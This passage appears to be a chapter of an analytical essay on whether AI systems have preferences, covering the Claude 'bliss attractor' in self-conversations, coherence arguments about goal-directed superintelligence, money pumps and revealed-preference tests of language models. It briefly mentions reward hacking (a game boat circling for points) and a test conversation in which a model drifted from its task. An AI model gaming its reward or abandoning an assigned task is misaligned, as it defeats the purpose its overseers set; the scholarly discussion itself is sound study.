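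Scott Alexander proposes a simpler explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. The model has a slight bias towards talking about consciousness and bliss, too small to notice in an ordinary reply, and the bias grows when the model keeps building on its own output. If spiritual talk made up 2% of the first message and grew by a tenth with each message, it would make up about 35% thirty messages later.

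This explains how the conversations could become so extreme, but it doesn't show whether the slight bias is a preference, because a mild liking for a subject and a verbal habit would grow in the same way.

Better evidence comes from a variation in which the two copies could end the conversation at any time. They did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had not reached the emoji or the silence. If bliss were a goal that the model planned for, it should have kept going. In the original set-up neither copy could stop, so the later stages may partly be what the model writes when it has nothing left to say but has to send another message. But the early exits don't show that the model would turn bliss down, because it may not have foreseen where the conversation was going.

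Other models do this too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models hold 60-message conversations with copies of themselves, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the stage each conversation had reached. Four models, from four different companies, settled into the spiritual stages within the first half. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than from the characteristics of a particular model. That seems too strong, because three of the seven models, including a Claude model, mostly avoided it.

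Ko and Geiping's own experiment also suggests that the model matters. They had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and found that each model, when talking to a copy of itself, developed its own style whatever the topic. When two different models talked, each tended to move towards the other's style, though not equally. Claude Haiku changed little and strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A model's style late in a conversation therefore depends partly on its partner, so it is risky to infer one model's preferences from what two models do together.

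### Sorting the loops

Going back to the start can serve the goal. In the second set of walks, a walker who has taken a wrong road must return before trying another, and one who picks at random needs five attempts on average. The trained network also went back, but then took the same wrong road again. Pipis and colleagues fixed this by changing the training walks to slightly favour roads the walker had not yet tried. The goal stayed the same, and at temperature 0 the network then found it every time without repeating a road.

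The boat and the bicycle earned the reward their designers had chosen by circling, so they had not malfunctioned in this way. Calling that reward "badly specified" means that it differed from what the designers wanted, which nobody could discover by studying the agent alone. Measured by the agent's reward, circling in the lagoon is as successful as a useful search.

It is harder to say whether a repeating language model has failed, because its stages of training had different objectives. A reasoning model that repeats a sentence until it reaches its length limit has failed to solve the problem. But in pre-training, the model learned to predict how a text continues, and if a text has already repeated a sentence twenty times, another repetition is a good prediction.

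The conversations between copies of Claude are hard to classify. Anthropic had not deliberately rewarded them, and the open-ended experiments set no task for them to interfere with, but in the automated tests the model sometimes drifted from the task it was given. One of those test conversations began with a plan for a criminal network that included cryptocurrency laundering, and ended with the model writing about a gateless gate.

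## If any behaviour maximises something, what do coherence arguments show?

In CoastRunners, the game's score shows that circling earned the boat points, but most loops have no score to check. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. An observer therefore can't tell what a system wants just by finding a utility function that its loop maximises.

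People use coherence arguments to show that an agent whose preferences break certain axioms will give up something it values and get nothing in return. Some reasoned from this that a future superintelligent AI would avoid such losses, so it must maximise the expected value of some utility function and therefore pursue goals. Shah grants that we could describe such an agent as maximising something, but denies that we can predict what it will do from that description.

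### One point for whatever happens

His method is to give utility 1 to the history that the system in fact produces and 0 to every other history. Take the list program, which sends the robot round the three rooms whatever happens. Suppose the robot starts in A, the account holds ten cents, and the operator charges a cent a move. The first lap looks like this:

A with 10 cents, B with 9, C with 8, A with 7.

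Each minute the robot could have stayed put or gone through either of two doors, so there were 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible histories. The utility function is:

U(A with 10, B with 9, C with 8, A with 7) = 1

U(any of the other 26 histories) = 0

The program gets 1, the maximum, so its behaviour is optimal. Staying in A and keeping all ten cents would get 0. Under this function, the three cents are not a loss, because the best possible history includes paying them. Even if the program pays for a thousand laps, someone can write a function that makes this behaviour optimal.

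Another version of the function scores actions one at a time. It gives a point whenever the system does what it would in fact do after the history so far. The list program then earns a point a minute, and no other behaviour earns more. (If a robot could prolong its run by departing from its usual behaviour, it might collect extra points later, so the function must give nothing after the first departure.)

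Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the argument with a creature that twitches on the ground. We can picture a robot with a random number generator controlling its motors. If it breaks down after an hour, the utility function it maximises gives the highest rank to the history in which it breaks down at exactly that moment. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would also maximise a utility function, but unlike the first robot, it would have a reason to avoid breaking down, and perhaps to get spare parts.

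The best-known theorem in this area does not rule such functions out. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity and two conditions on how the agent treats probabilities. In a world without chance, only completeness and transitivity constrain the agent, and a ranking that puts one history at the top and ties all the rest satisfies both.

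### Which functions should count?

One response is to count only the state at some future time. This rules out Shah's function, which rewards the route. As the toy theorem about the three rooms showed, a program that would keep looping up to the final minute cannot be aiming at any particular room. If money at the end counts too, paying for laps is a mistake, since the robot could have finished in A with ten cents instead of seven.

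The list program might still be indifferent to everything, in which case any behaviour is optimal. Nobody picked utilities for the program, so we can't dismiss this as unlikely just because utilities picked at random from a continuous range would almost never be exactly equal.

The restriction also excludes goals that people have, such as the musician's wish to play a song from beginning to end. To explain why a system would rank future states in the first place, defenders of coherence arguments point to training. Reinforcement learning usually grades outcomes, so it should weed out strategies that waste effort by going in circles, and natural selection should do the same. This is a good reason to expect many trained systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how people train them and doesn't follow from coherence alone. There are also exceptions, such as the boat, whose training rewarded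 going in circles.

A more promising response is to look at what the system would do in situations that did not arise. The function that scores actions one at a time already fits how the system would respond to every history, so the operator has to put the same outcomes into different choices by changing what the actions lead to. The rule program's answers about noon formed a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the three rooms fits them.

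Shah later conceded that the claim "it maximises expected utility" is not empty if we know a system's counterfactual behaviour. He then asked how anyone could know that behaviour for a future AI if they assume only that it is intelligent. This is a fair question about future AI, but it is much easier to answer for an existing system, because the operator can run it again with different options.

We can still explain the cycle away. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. But staying at home makes her a coward only when the alternative was mountaineering. If we count staying at home instead of mountaineering and staying at home instead of visiting Rome as different outcomes, her cycle disappears. We could explain away the rule program's cycle in the same way, by treating "B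 when the alternative was A" and "B when the alternative was C" as different outcomes.

Gustafsson therefore proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. By this standard, the woman can rationally care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that one alternative was on offer and not another. This works tolerably well for people because we have views about what a person can reasonably care about. It's hard to say what the rule program could reasonably care about, so the operator would do better to read its code and see which differences it responds to.

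A third response is to require a description shorter than the behaviour it describes. A hundred options make 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, so a complete record of a system's choices has 4,950 entries. If the choices fit a ranking, a list of 100 items can replace the whole record. This test becomes much harder to pass by chance as the number of options grows. With three options, six of the eight possible patterns of choice fit a ranking and the other two are cycles. With a hundred options, the probability that random choices would fit some ranking is about 1 in 10^1332.

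Shah's functions fail the test, because the function for a random twitcher has to include every twitch. The list program is a more awkward case because its function, "one point for each move in the order B, C, A", is very short. But the program is equally short, so we gain nothing by adding the function. The touring program's score, by contrast, is one line long, and an observer can use it to work out what the program will do when someone locks a door or raises the fee.

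A short description of the choices shows that they have an order, but not what produces them. For example, the choices made by the program with three fruit rules fitted a ranking, even though the program didn't contain one.

### Two parked cars and an artificial liver

Grace thinks Shah's argument leaves out what is inside the system. An observer may be able to interpret any behaviour as coherent, but whether the system is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple are stuck, because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

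Her other example is closer to current AI. An assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally switches to a $6 membership that allows only evening use. The user now pays $6 for less access than the $5 membership gave. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it simply favours gym membership, better membership and money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards, even if an observer could invent a function that its purchases maximise.

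This seems right about the assistant as Grace describes it, but she has stipulated what it favours. In the discussion under Grace's post, Ngo objects that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to maximise expected utility. Every system has a utility function if we define it by behaviour, and if we define it by something internal, we need to say what. He notices that Grace falls back on behaviour in a footnote, where she says that whether something counts as a preference seems to depend on whether it tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others.

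Ngo compares utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, for instance that having more is always better. Health points resemble something real, since people die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a person has a particular number of them.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such theorems could still be a great advance. Suppose someone proved that the best way for doctors to decide whom to treat first involves giving each patient a number that behaves like health points. Doctors would benefit even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that this would help with setting priorities, much as utilities do in economics, but not with designing an artificial liver, because an engineer who aimed for "the liver with the most health points" would learn nothing about cells or metabolism.

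Whether a program has preferences is a question about how it produces its choices. A utility function can summarise a trained network's choices very well without showing which part of the network, if any, ranks the options. Ngo's objection does not rule out such a part, but researchers still have to find one and explain why it counts as a preference.

### The dealer who asks again

Even if an operator somehow established that a system ranks the rooms in a circle, the system would not necessarily lose money. The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that an agent that plans ahead can escape the ordinary money pump, because refusing a trade ends the trading.

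In *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000), the dealer repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to a fixed number of offers. Refusing no longer guarantees that the agent keeps what it has, because it may accept the next time. This kind of pump worked on the pizza diner.

That pump works only if the diner keeps trusting her own rationality after an irrational move. Rabinowicz had claimed that this problem could arise only at the final offer, where there are no later choices to predict. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty pointed out that it already arises at the second offer if she has irrationally refused the first.

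His own pump needs no predictions. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. The seller announces three trades:

1. a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry;
2. a pint of strawberry for a pint of chocolate;
3. a pint of chocolate for a pint of vanilla.

Whatever Jones does about the other two trades, each trade gives her a flavour she prefers to the one she hands over, so she accepts all three. She ends up with one pint of each again, but less money. Foreseeing this doesn't help her, because if she refuses only the first trade, she ends up with two pints of vanilla and one of chocolate. She then has a pint of vanilla and some extra money instead of a pint of strawberry, and she prefers the strawberry to the vanilla and money together.

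Dougherty admits that the pump works only if the agent's preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she has and her choices do not influence each other. If refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse the rest, she should refuse it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that one bad choice might damage her judgement, so that she turns down later trades precisely because she prefers to accept them. The pump also fails against a robot that ranks rooms, because the robot cannot start with one of each room.

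In the meantime Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, had described a case in which an agent with foresight defeats itself without having to trust its judgement after a mistake. The agent passes up a sure gain, but nobody else profits. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz changed the case so that the agent pays at the start, which produced the three offers that caught the planner with the rooms. By adding more offers, they can make an agent pay over a million dollars for something it could have kept for nothing, provided its preferences remain cyclic when each small extra cost is included.

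Gustafsson regards this as the best money pump against cyclic preferences, and it does avoid the faults of the others. He concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational, but he does not argue that they are likely to do harm, and he considers it irrelevant whether anyone will ever meet such a dealer. Even the step from exploitation to irrationality is open to question, and Rabinowicz questioned it in the paper that introduced the persistent dealer.

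An agent could also avoid losing money by being resolute, which means making a plan and sticking to it. It would decide to refuse all three offers and then do so, although it would prefer to accept the last. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice. Perhaps it is, but a programmer could program a robot to do this in a few minutes, and the robot would keep its money.

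### Are there any coherence theorems?

Knowing whether an advanced AI is rational is not enough to predict what it will do. Many researchers who want to make such predictions have appealed to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to do worse than it could have done by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them shows this.

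The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects axioms with utility functions and does not mention losses. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but they need further assumptions that may be false, so Thornley does not count them as theorems.

His main example concerns completeness. Suppose an agent cannot rank a Fabergé egg against its lost wedding album, and still cannot when a dollar is added to the egg. If it starts with the egg and a dollar, it might swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, since neither swap goes against its preferences. It has then lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down.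 Having given up the egg and the dollar, it will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. He proves that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences.

The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, so it does not cover cycles. But the policy can still be applied to the agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. The dealer offers it A for a cent, then C for nothing, then B for nothing. If it reaches the last offer, it has already turned down C, which it prefers to B, so the policy forbids B and it stays in A. Knowing that it would end up in A, which it prefers to C, it turns down C and refuses to pay the cent. It keeps its room and its money, but at the last offer it has to choose A although it prefers B. So Thornley's policy protects an agent with cyclic preferences only by making it resolute. Gustafsson's argument against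 cycles does not assume completeness either, though one of his arguments for full transitivity does.

Thornley's critics replied that the theorems exist and are obviously relevant to coherence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found completeness a reasonable assumption. He challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and does not seem very dumb. Others complained that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. The writers he criticises had mostly used the term more loosely, to mean that if an agent avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour, we can view it as having some kind of consistency.

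The dispute over the name doesn't matter much. Thornley seems to be right on the substance, because none of these replies derives "maximises expected utility" from "avoids needless losses" without assuming something like completeness. Habryka's challenge is a reason to think this assumption may often hold in practice, but it isn't a proof.

### Who would mend the cycle?

A system may keep its cyclic preferences even if they cost it money. AI Impacts, on a page written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for a system to reform itself. It must be able to detect the problem. The realistic risk of loss must be large enough for it to bother. It must respond to the loss by becoming coherent, rather than by deciding that the loss is fine because it is the sum of several good exchanges. And it must be able to change its own preferences.

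The rule program meets none of these conditions. It compares two rooms at a time, never adds up the cost of a lap, and has no instruction for editing its rules. It will keep paying for laps as long as the fee stays at one cent and the account has money.

Someone else might change the system. Grace mentions makers who correct a system that wastes their money, and competition in which wasteful systems lose out. Suppose you refuse to buy a red ball for $13, but your AI pays $15 for one because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be coherent, but together you have done badly, so you have a reason to adjust it. That pressure comes from your preferences and would exist even if the AI had none.

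Grace also suggests that a creature that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably reform by settling on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to come to value the exact series of trades it has already made. If so, reform could produce functions like Shah's but probably won't, and systems that become more coherent will usually look more goal-directed too. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and observes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. More capable language models do choose in cycles less often, which such a pressure might help to explain.

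By the end of their exchange, Shah and Grace largely agreed. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, or having some drive towards something at least sometimes, from strongly having goals, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence arguments give a system with weak goals some reason to develop strong ones. But he had denied that intelligence alone guarantees weak goals, and he thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

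Both of them therefore take coherence arguments to apply only where a system already has preferences that its choices might thwart. This is why the operator cannot use the arguments to find out whether a looping program has preferences. At a cent a move, all three of his programs pay the same for a lap, but only the rule program loses anything by its own standards. The operator can know this only if he already knows what each program ranks, which is what he was trying to find out.

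He also could not argue that a system has preferences because it never incurs losses. The list program has no standards of its own, so it never does worse by them than it could have done. It also maximises a utility function, the one that gives 1 to its own history and 0 to the other 26.

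## How do economists infer preferences from choices, and do language models pass their tests?

Economists face a version of the operator's problem, because they can see what shoppers buy but not how shoppers rank things. They want to know whether a ranking could explain the purchases. Economists once explained purchases by the pleasure people got from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should make do with rankings. Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference through choice.

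Economists infer a shopper's preferences by comparing what she buys with what else her budget allowed. If she has $9 to spend and buys one bundle (a combination of goods), they say that bundle is "revealed preferred" to every other bundle she could have afforded.

### Two trips to the shop

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and loaves of bread. On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys one apple and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and one loaf.

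| | Cost of 1 apple and 4 loaves | Cost of 4 apples and 1 loaf |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | $9 (bought) | $6 |
| Tuesday | $6 | $9 (bought) |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had $3 left for more food. If she always likes more food better than less, she must strictly prefer Monday's bundle, because otherwise Tuesday's bundle with $3 of extra food would have been better than what she bought. But by the same reasoning, her purchase on Tuesday shows that she strictly prefers Tuesday's bundle, so no single ranking fits both trips.

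The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules this out. If a chain of purchases of any length reveals that one bundle is at least as good as another, the shopper must never buy the second bundle when the first would have cost her less. GARP therefore rules out every revealed cycle that contains a strict preference.

A longer cycle can occur without any two purchases contradicting each other, but only if there are at least three goods. Suppose the fruit trader has $2 a day and buys one piece of fruit:

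| | Apple | Pear | Quince | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | an apple |
| Day 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | a pear |
| Day 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | a quince |

A shopper buys an apple when she could have bought a pear, a pear when she could have bought a quince, and a quince when she could have bought an apple. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they form a cycle. On the day she bought the pear, for example, she could not afford an apple. With only two goods, any set of purchases that violates the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) includes two that directly contradict each other. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) therefore uses three goods in its experiment.

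### From purchases to a utility function

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about finite sets of purchases, which Hal Varian restated in terms of GARP in 1982. In Varian's version, some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits the purchases exactly when they satisfy GARP. "Increasing" means that more is better, and "concave" means roughly that extra amounts never become more valuable as the shopper gets more. Someone who maximises such a function will clearly satisfy GARP, but it is surprising that satisfying GARP is enough to guarantee that such a function exists. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if the purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of them could show that the shopper was not maximising utility.

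To find the function, one looks for a utility U for each purchase and a positive number λ for what an extra dollar was worth on that trip. For any two purchases s and t, they must satisfy:

U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices)

For the shopper with the apples and loaves, this gives:

U(Tuesday) ≤ U(Monday) − 3λ(Monday)

U(Monday) ≤ U(Tuesday) − 3λ(Tuesday)

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −3 × (λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday)), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

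As the previous section explained, some utility function can fit any behaviour. Afriat's theorem avoids this problem with two assumptions. The first is that the shopper prefers more to less, which rules out explaining her purchases as indifference to everything. The second is that a loaf on Monday is the same good as a loaf on Tuesday, which rules out giving each purchase its own utility function.

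### How much did she waste?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a shopper who makes one small slip in fifty trips fails it. Afriat therefore also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly someone fails.

To calculate the index, we multiply every budget by a fraction e and count a bundle as affordable only if it fits the reduced budget. The shopper spent $9 each day and the other bundle cost $6, so the other bundle is affordable when 6 ≤ 9e, or when e is at least 2/3. If e is above 2/3, the other bundle costs less than the reduced budget on both days, so the contradiction remains. If e is exactly 2/3, it costs the whole reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. The index is the largest e that removes all violations, which here is 2/3. Someone who satisfies GARP scores 1.

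The shopper may have wasted a third of her money. On Monday she paid $9, when $6 would have bought a bundle that, judging by Tuesday's purchase, she liked better. Or her tastes may have changed overnight. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that the first explanation needs only prices and quantities, while the second needs some knowledge of preferences, which nobody can observe. But the first explanation is sometimes wrong. A family that gets more out of food during a festival, and buys more of it then despite higher prices, can fail GARP without wasting anything.

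The index can also hide a large mistake if the same cycle contains a small one. Suppose the other bundle had cost $8.55 on Tuesday instead of $6. Removing either of its two links breaks the cycle, and the Tuesday link disappears as soon as e drops below 0.95. The index would therefore be 0.95, even though the shopper could have saved a third of her money on Monday. If the other bundle had cost exactly $9 on Tuesday, the index would be 1 even though GARP fails. Andrews shows that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and each choice depends only on its own budget.

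### Could a random shopper pass?

Passing a test means little if almost anyone would pass it. Economists check this with a method Bronars proposed in 1987. They simulate shoppers who pick a random point on each budget line, then count how many violate GARP.

Suppose the shopper on the two trips above chooses at random. If she spends all $9 on Monday, she can buy anything from 0 to 4.5 loaves (allowing fractions) and spend the rest on apples. Her bundle would have cost less than $9 on Tuesday only if it contains more than 3 loaves, which is true of a third of the possible choices. Likewise, a third of Tuesday's choices would have cost less on Monday. She violates GARP only if both happen, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Eight out of nine random shoppers would therefore pass, so an experiment needs many more than two budgets.

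A third good lets an experimenter catch longer cycles, but adding many more can make the test easier for random choosers to pass. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of budgets, under mild conditions on prices, the share of random choosers who pass approaches 1 as the number of goods grows. A violation requires some bundles to be heavy in goods that were cheap on another trip. A random shopper with many goods to choose from usually spreads her money thinly, so her bundles rarely contain enough of those goods to produce a violation. In simulations based on real grocery prices, more than 90% of random choosers passed with ten budgets and nine goods, and 95% passed with fifty budgets and twenty goods.

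### GPT goes shopping

The first researchers to give a language model this test were Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They told it to act as a human decision maker and choose the solutions it liked most, and gave it 100 points to divide between two goods. It did this for 25 different pairs of prices in each of four domains:

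- two risky investments;
- money today and money in a month;
- money for itself and money for a stranger;
- meat and tomatoes.

GPT made each set of 25 decisions 100 times, and 347 people took part in a parallel experiment. GPT's average efficiency was between 0.997 and 0.999 in every domain, while people averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. In each domain, between 81 and 95 of GPT's 100 runs had no GARP violations. Passing by luck was unlikely, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But the test used only two goods, so GPT could not have shown a cycle like the fruit trader's.

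Chen and colleagues then reworded the prices from "1 point = X units", the form used in the main experiment, to "Y points = 1 unit". GPT's average efficiency fell to about 0.9 in three domains and 0.70 in the domain about sharing with a stranger. When they replaced the free division of points with a list of eleven options, the averages fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores also fell, but by less. Telling GPT to be old or young, male or female, or more or less educated made no noticeable difference, and neither did a higher temperature.

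The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT's choices suggest that it did not simply have preferences about meat and tomatoes and sometimes misread the prices. In all four domains, the function was close to √x + √y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. People's functions differed much more from one domain to another.

A very simple program could make the choices that maximise √x + √y by dividing the points in proportion to the number of units each point buys. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, the program spends 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. It would satisfy GARP perfectly and would buy less of a good when its price rose, which Chen and colleagues also checked. It would do the same for investments, for money and for gifts to strangers, because it ignores what the goods are. The close fit doesn't prove that GPT was following such a rule,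 but the rule would explain why its "tastes" in four unrelated matters were so alike. A rule that depends on how the numbers appear might also fail when someone writes the prices the other way round.

An even simpler program that spends all its points on whichever good comes first also gets an efficiency of 1. So a pass shows that a utility function can represent the choices, but the program that made them may not value anything. A pass also doesn't identify the function, since many different ones fit the same finite set of choices.

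### Later tests

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports the efficiency index for four models. GPT and DeepSeek scored above the human range, while Llama and Qwen may have fallen within it. All four did significantly better than simulated random choosers.

The effect of giving a model a role is less clear. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini the same kind of budget task under different instructions. Its average efficiency was 0.916 as a plain assistant, 0.298 as an economist and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert. Taken literally, the last figure means the biotechnology expert could have done as well with about an eighth of its points. I don't put much weight on these numbers, because Wen also reports 99 violations for the plain assistant and gives an efficiency of 0.873 for the GPT model that Chen and colleagues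 tested, which matches none of their main results.

People do not score especially well on harder versions of the test. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, revisited an earlier experiment in which 154 people each faced fifty budgets with three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP across all fifty, and the average efficiency was 0.870. GPT's 0.997 came from 25 budgets with two goods, so the figures are not comparable.

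In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models simple choices between investment portfolios, without budgets. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities are exactly those of a random utility model, in which each option's utility is its score plus random noise and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the scores as utilities when they interpret the answers. But the same equivalence holds for every word a language model writes. In the middle of a recipe, "salt" might have a higher score than "pepper",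 and few people would call that a preference for salt.

Scores given within one prompt are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster compared three portfolios in three separate prompts. When two of the answers implied an order, they checked whether the third agreed with it. Random answers would agree half the time. For eleven of the twelve models, the third answer agreed in 95.7% to 100% of cases. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it agreed in 85.7%, so about one in seven of its triples formed a cycle. Statistical tests are needed to tell whether such cycles are more than noise.

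They also offered each model the same portfolio as both option A and option B. An unbiased model would choose each letter half the time. Six of the seven models with openly available weights favoured the first option. The seventh, Gemma 4, did not, but its choices were also very far from an even split, as were those of all five commercial models.

A habit of always taking the first option can produce cycles by itself. A model with this habit will pick A, B and C in turn when asked to choose between A and B, then B and C, then C and A. Buchanan and Foster prevented this by asking every question in both orders and averaging the scores before they tested transitivity. That is the right way to look for an underlying ranking, but the habit can still affect the answer a user gets by asking once. According to Buchanan and Foster, the habit matters only when the portfolios are identical or nearly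 so, and then a biased choice costs little.

The models did worst when a third portfolio was added to the first two. It had a lower return and a higher risk than either, so there was no reason to choose it, and it should not have affected the odds between the other two. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster's index for it is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. The models' averages ranged from 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 to 0.122 for Gemma 4. The third portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model favoured one of the other two, but it could reverse their order when they were close.

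All twelve models avoided risk, though to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster then trained two copies of the smaller Llama to follow utility functions they had chosen, one almost neutral towards risk and the other clearly averse to it. Their method recovered both attitudes almost exactly from choices the copies had not met in training. It can therefore find a utility function that someone has put there. Both copies also scored above 0.95 for transitivity, so consistency reveals nothing about which attitude a model has. (Recovering a system's aim from its decisions is a separate problem.)

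### The last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in 1993 that we can't call choices inconsistent unless we know what the chooser wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices are reasonable, even though the orange appears to reverse her preference between an apple and nothing.

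In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On his next visit the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves in a hurry. He could still have had tea, but he has learned something about his friend from the offer of cocaine.

We could make Erna's choices consistent by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when there is also an orange" as different outcomes, much as staying at home was cowardly only when the alternative was mountaineering. But we know to draw that distinction only because we know about Erna's manners, which we did not learn from her choices of fruit.

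Some economists reply that these questions fall outside economics. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that standard economics "does not address mental processes". On their view, a preference is a pattern in someone's choices, not the cause of that pattern. They could describe Erna's choices by distinguishing more finely between the options, without explaining why she made them. The philosopher Johanna Thoma offers a more modest defence, arguing that economists often have good reasons, given their particular purposes, to leave the causes of choice unexamined. Someone who forecasts apple sales, for example, may not need to know how politeness affects people's choices.

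Thoma's defence seems right about sales of apples, but it doesn't help much here, because people who ask whether a language model has preferences often disagree about what goes on inside it. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, the program that divides points in proportion has preferences about meat, and language models easily meet the same standard. Anyone who thinks that standard is too low needs to look at more than the model's choices.

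Sen's objection also affects how we should read the failures. The third portfolio gave the models no obvious information about the other two, so it is hard to defend the change in odds as we defend Erna. GPT's trouble with reworded prices could have another explanation, because someone who misunderstands a price list can buy the wrong things while her tastes stay the same. A test based only on purchases will record a violation whether she misunderstood the prices or her tastes changed.

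### What is on the menu?

A shopper's budget depends on her money and the prices, but a language model has no money, so researchers describe a budget in the prompt, as Chen and colleagues did with their 100 points. When they reworded the prices, GPT's choices became much less consistent, even though every budget stayed the same.

A model can also choose something other than the options offered. When Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose A or B, the larger Llama 3.1 assigned about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. They treat this as a sign of incomplete preferences, but the model may have been about to begin its answer with another word.

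Researchers can at least control which answers they offer. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applies a version of GARP to moral questions. Each model takes the same survey several times, with different but overlapping sets of permitted answers. If a model gives one answer when another is permitted, it reveals a preference for the one it gave, as a shopper does when choosing between bundles.

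It is harder to decide which choices should be consistent with one another. Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role throughout a set of questions, because a cautious pensioner and a reckless trader need not make the same choices. But he counts it as a violation when rewording a problem changes the model's choice. This is sensible if the aim is to build a reliable adviser, but it is less clear how to tell a new wording from a new role when testing whether the model has preferences, since both are changes to the text.

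GPT's choices also had no consequences for it. It never received any meat or tomatoes, and it had a fresh 100 points for every decision, however it had spent the previous 100. Afriat's theorem assumes that the shopper would rather have more than less. That is usually a safe assumption about a person buying her own dinner, but the only basis for it in GPT's case was an instruction to behave like a human decision maker.

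## Are the cycles in language models' choices noise or structure?

Budgets work well for goods with prices, but many outcomes people want to ask an AI about have no price. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead described two outcomes to a language model, asked which it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Their 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. The model's answers didn't cause any of these outcomes, so the experiment measured stated preferences.

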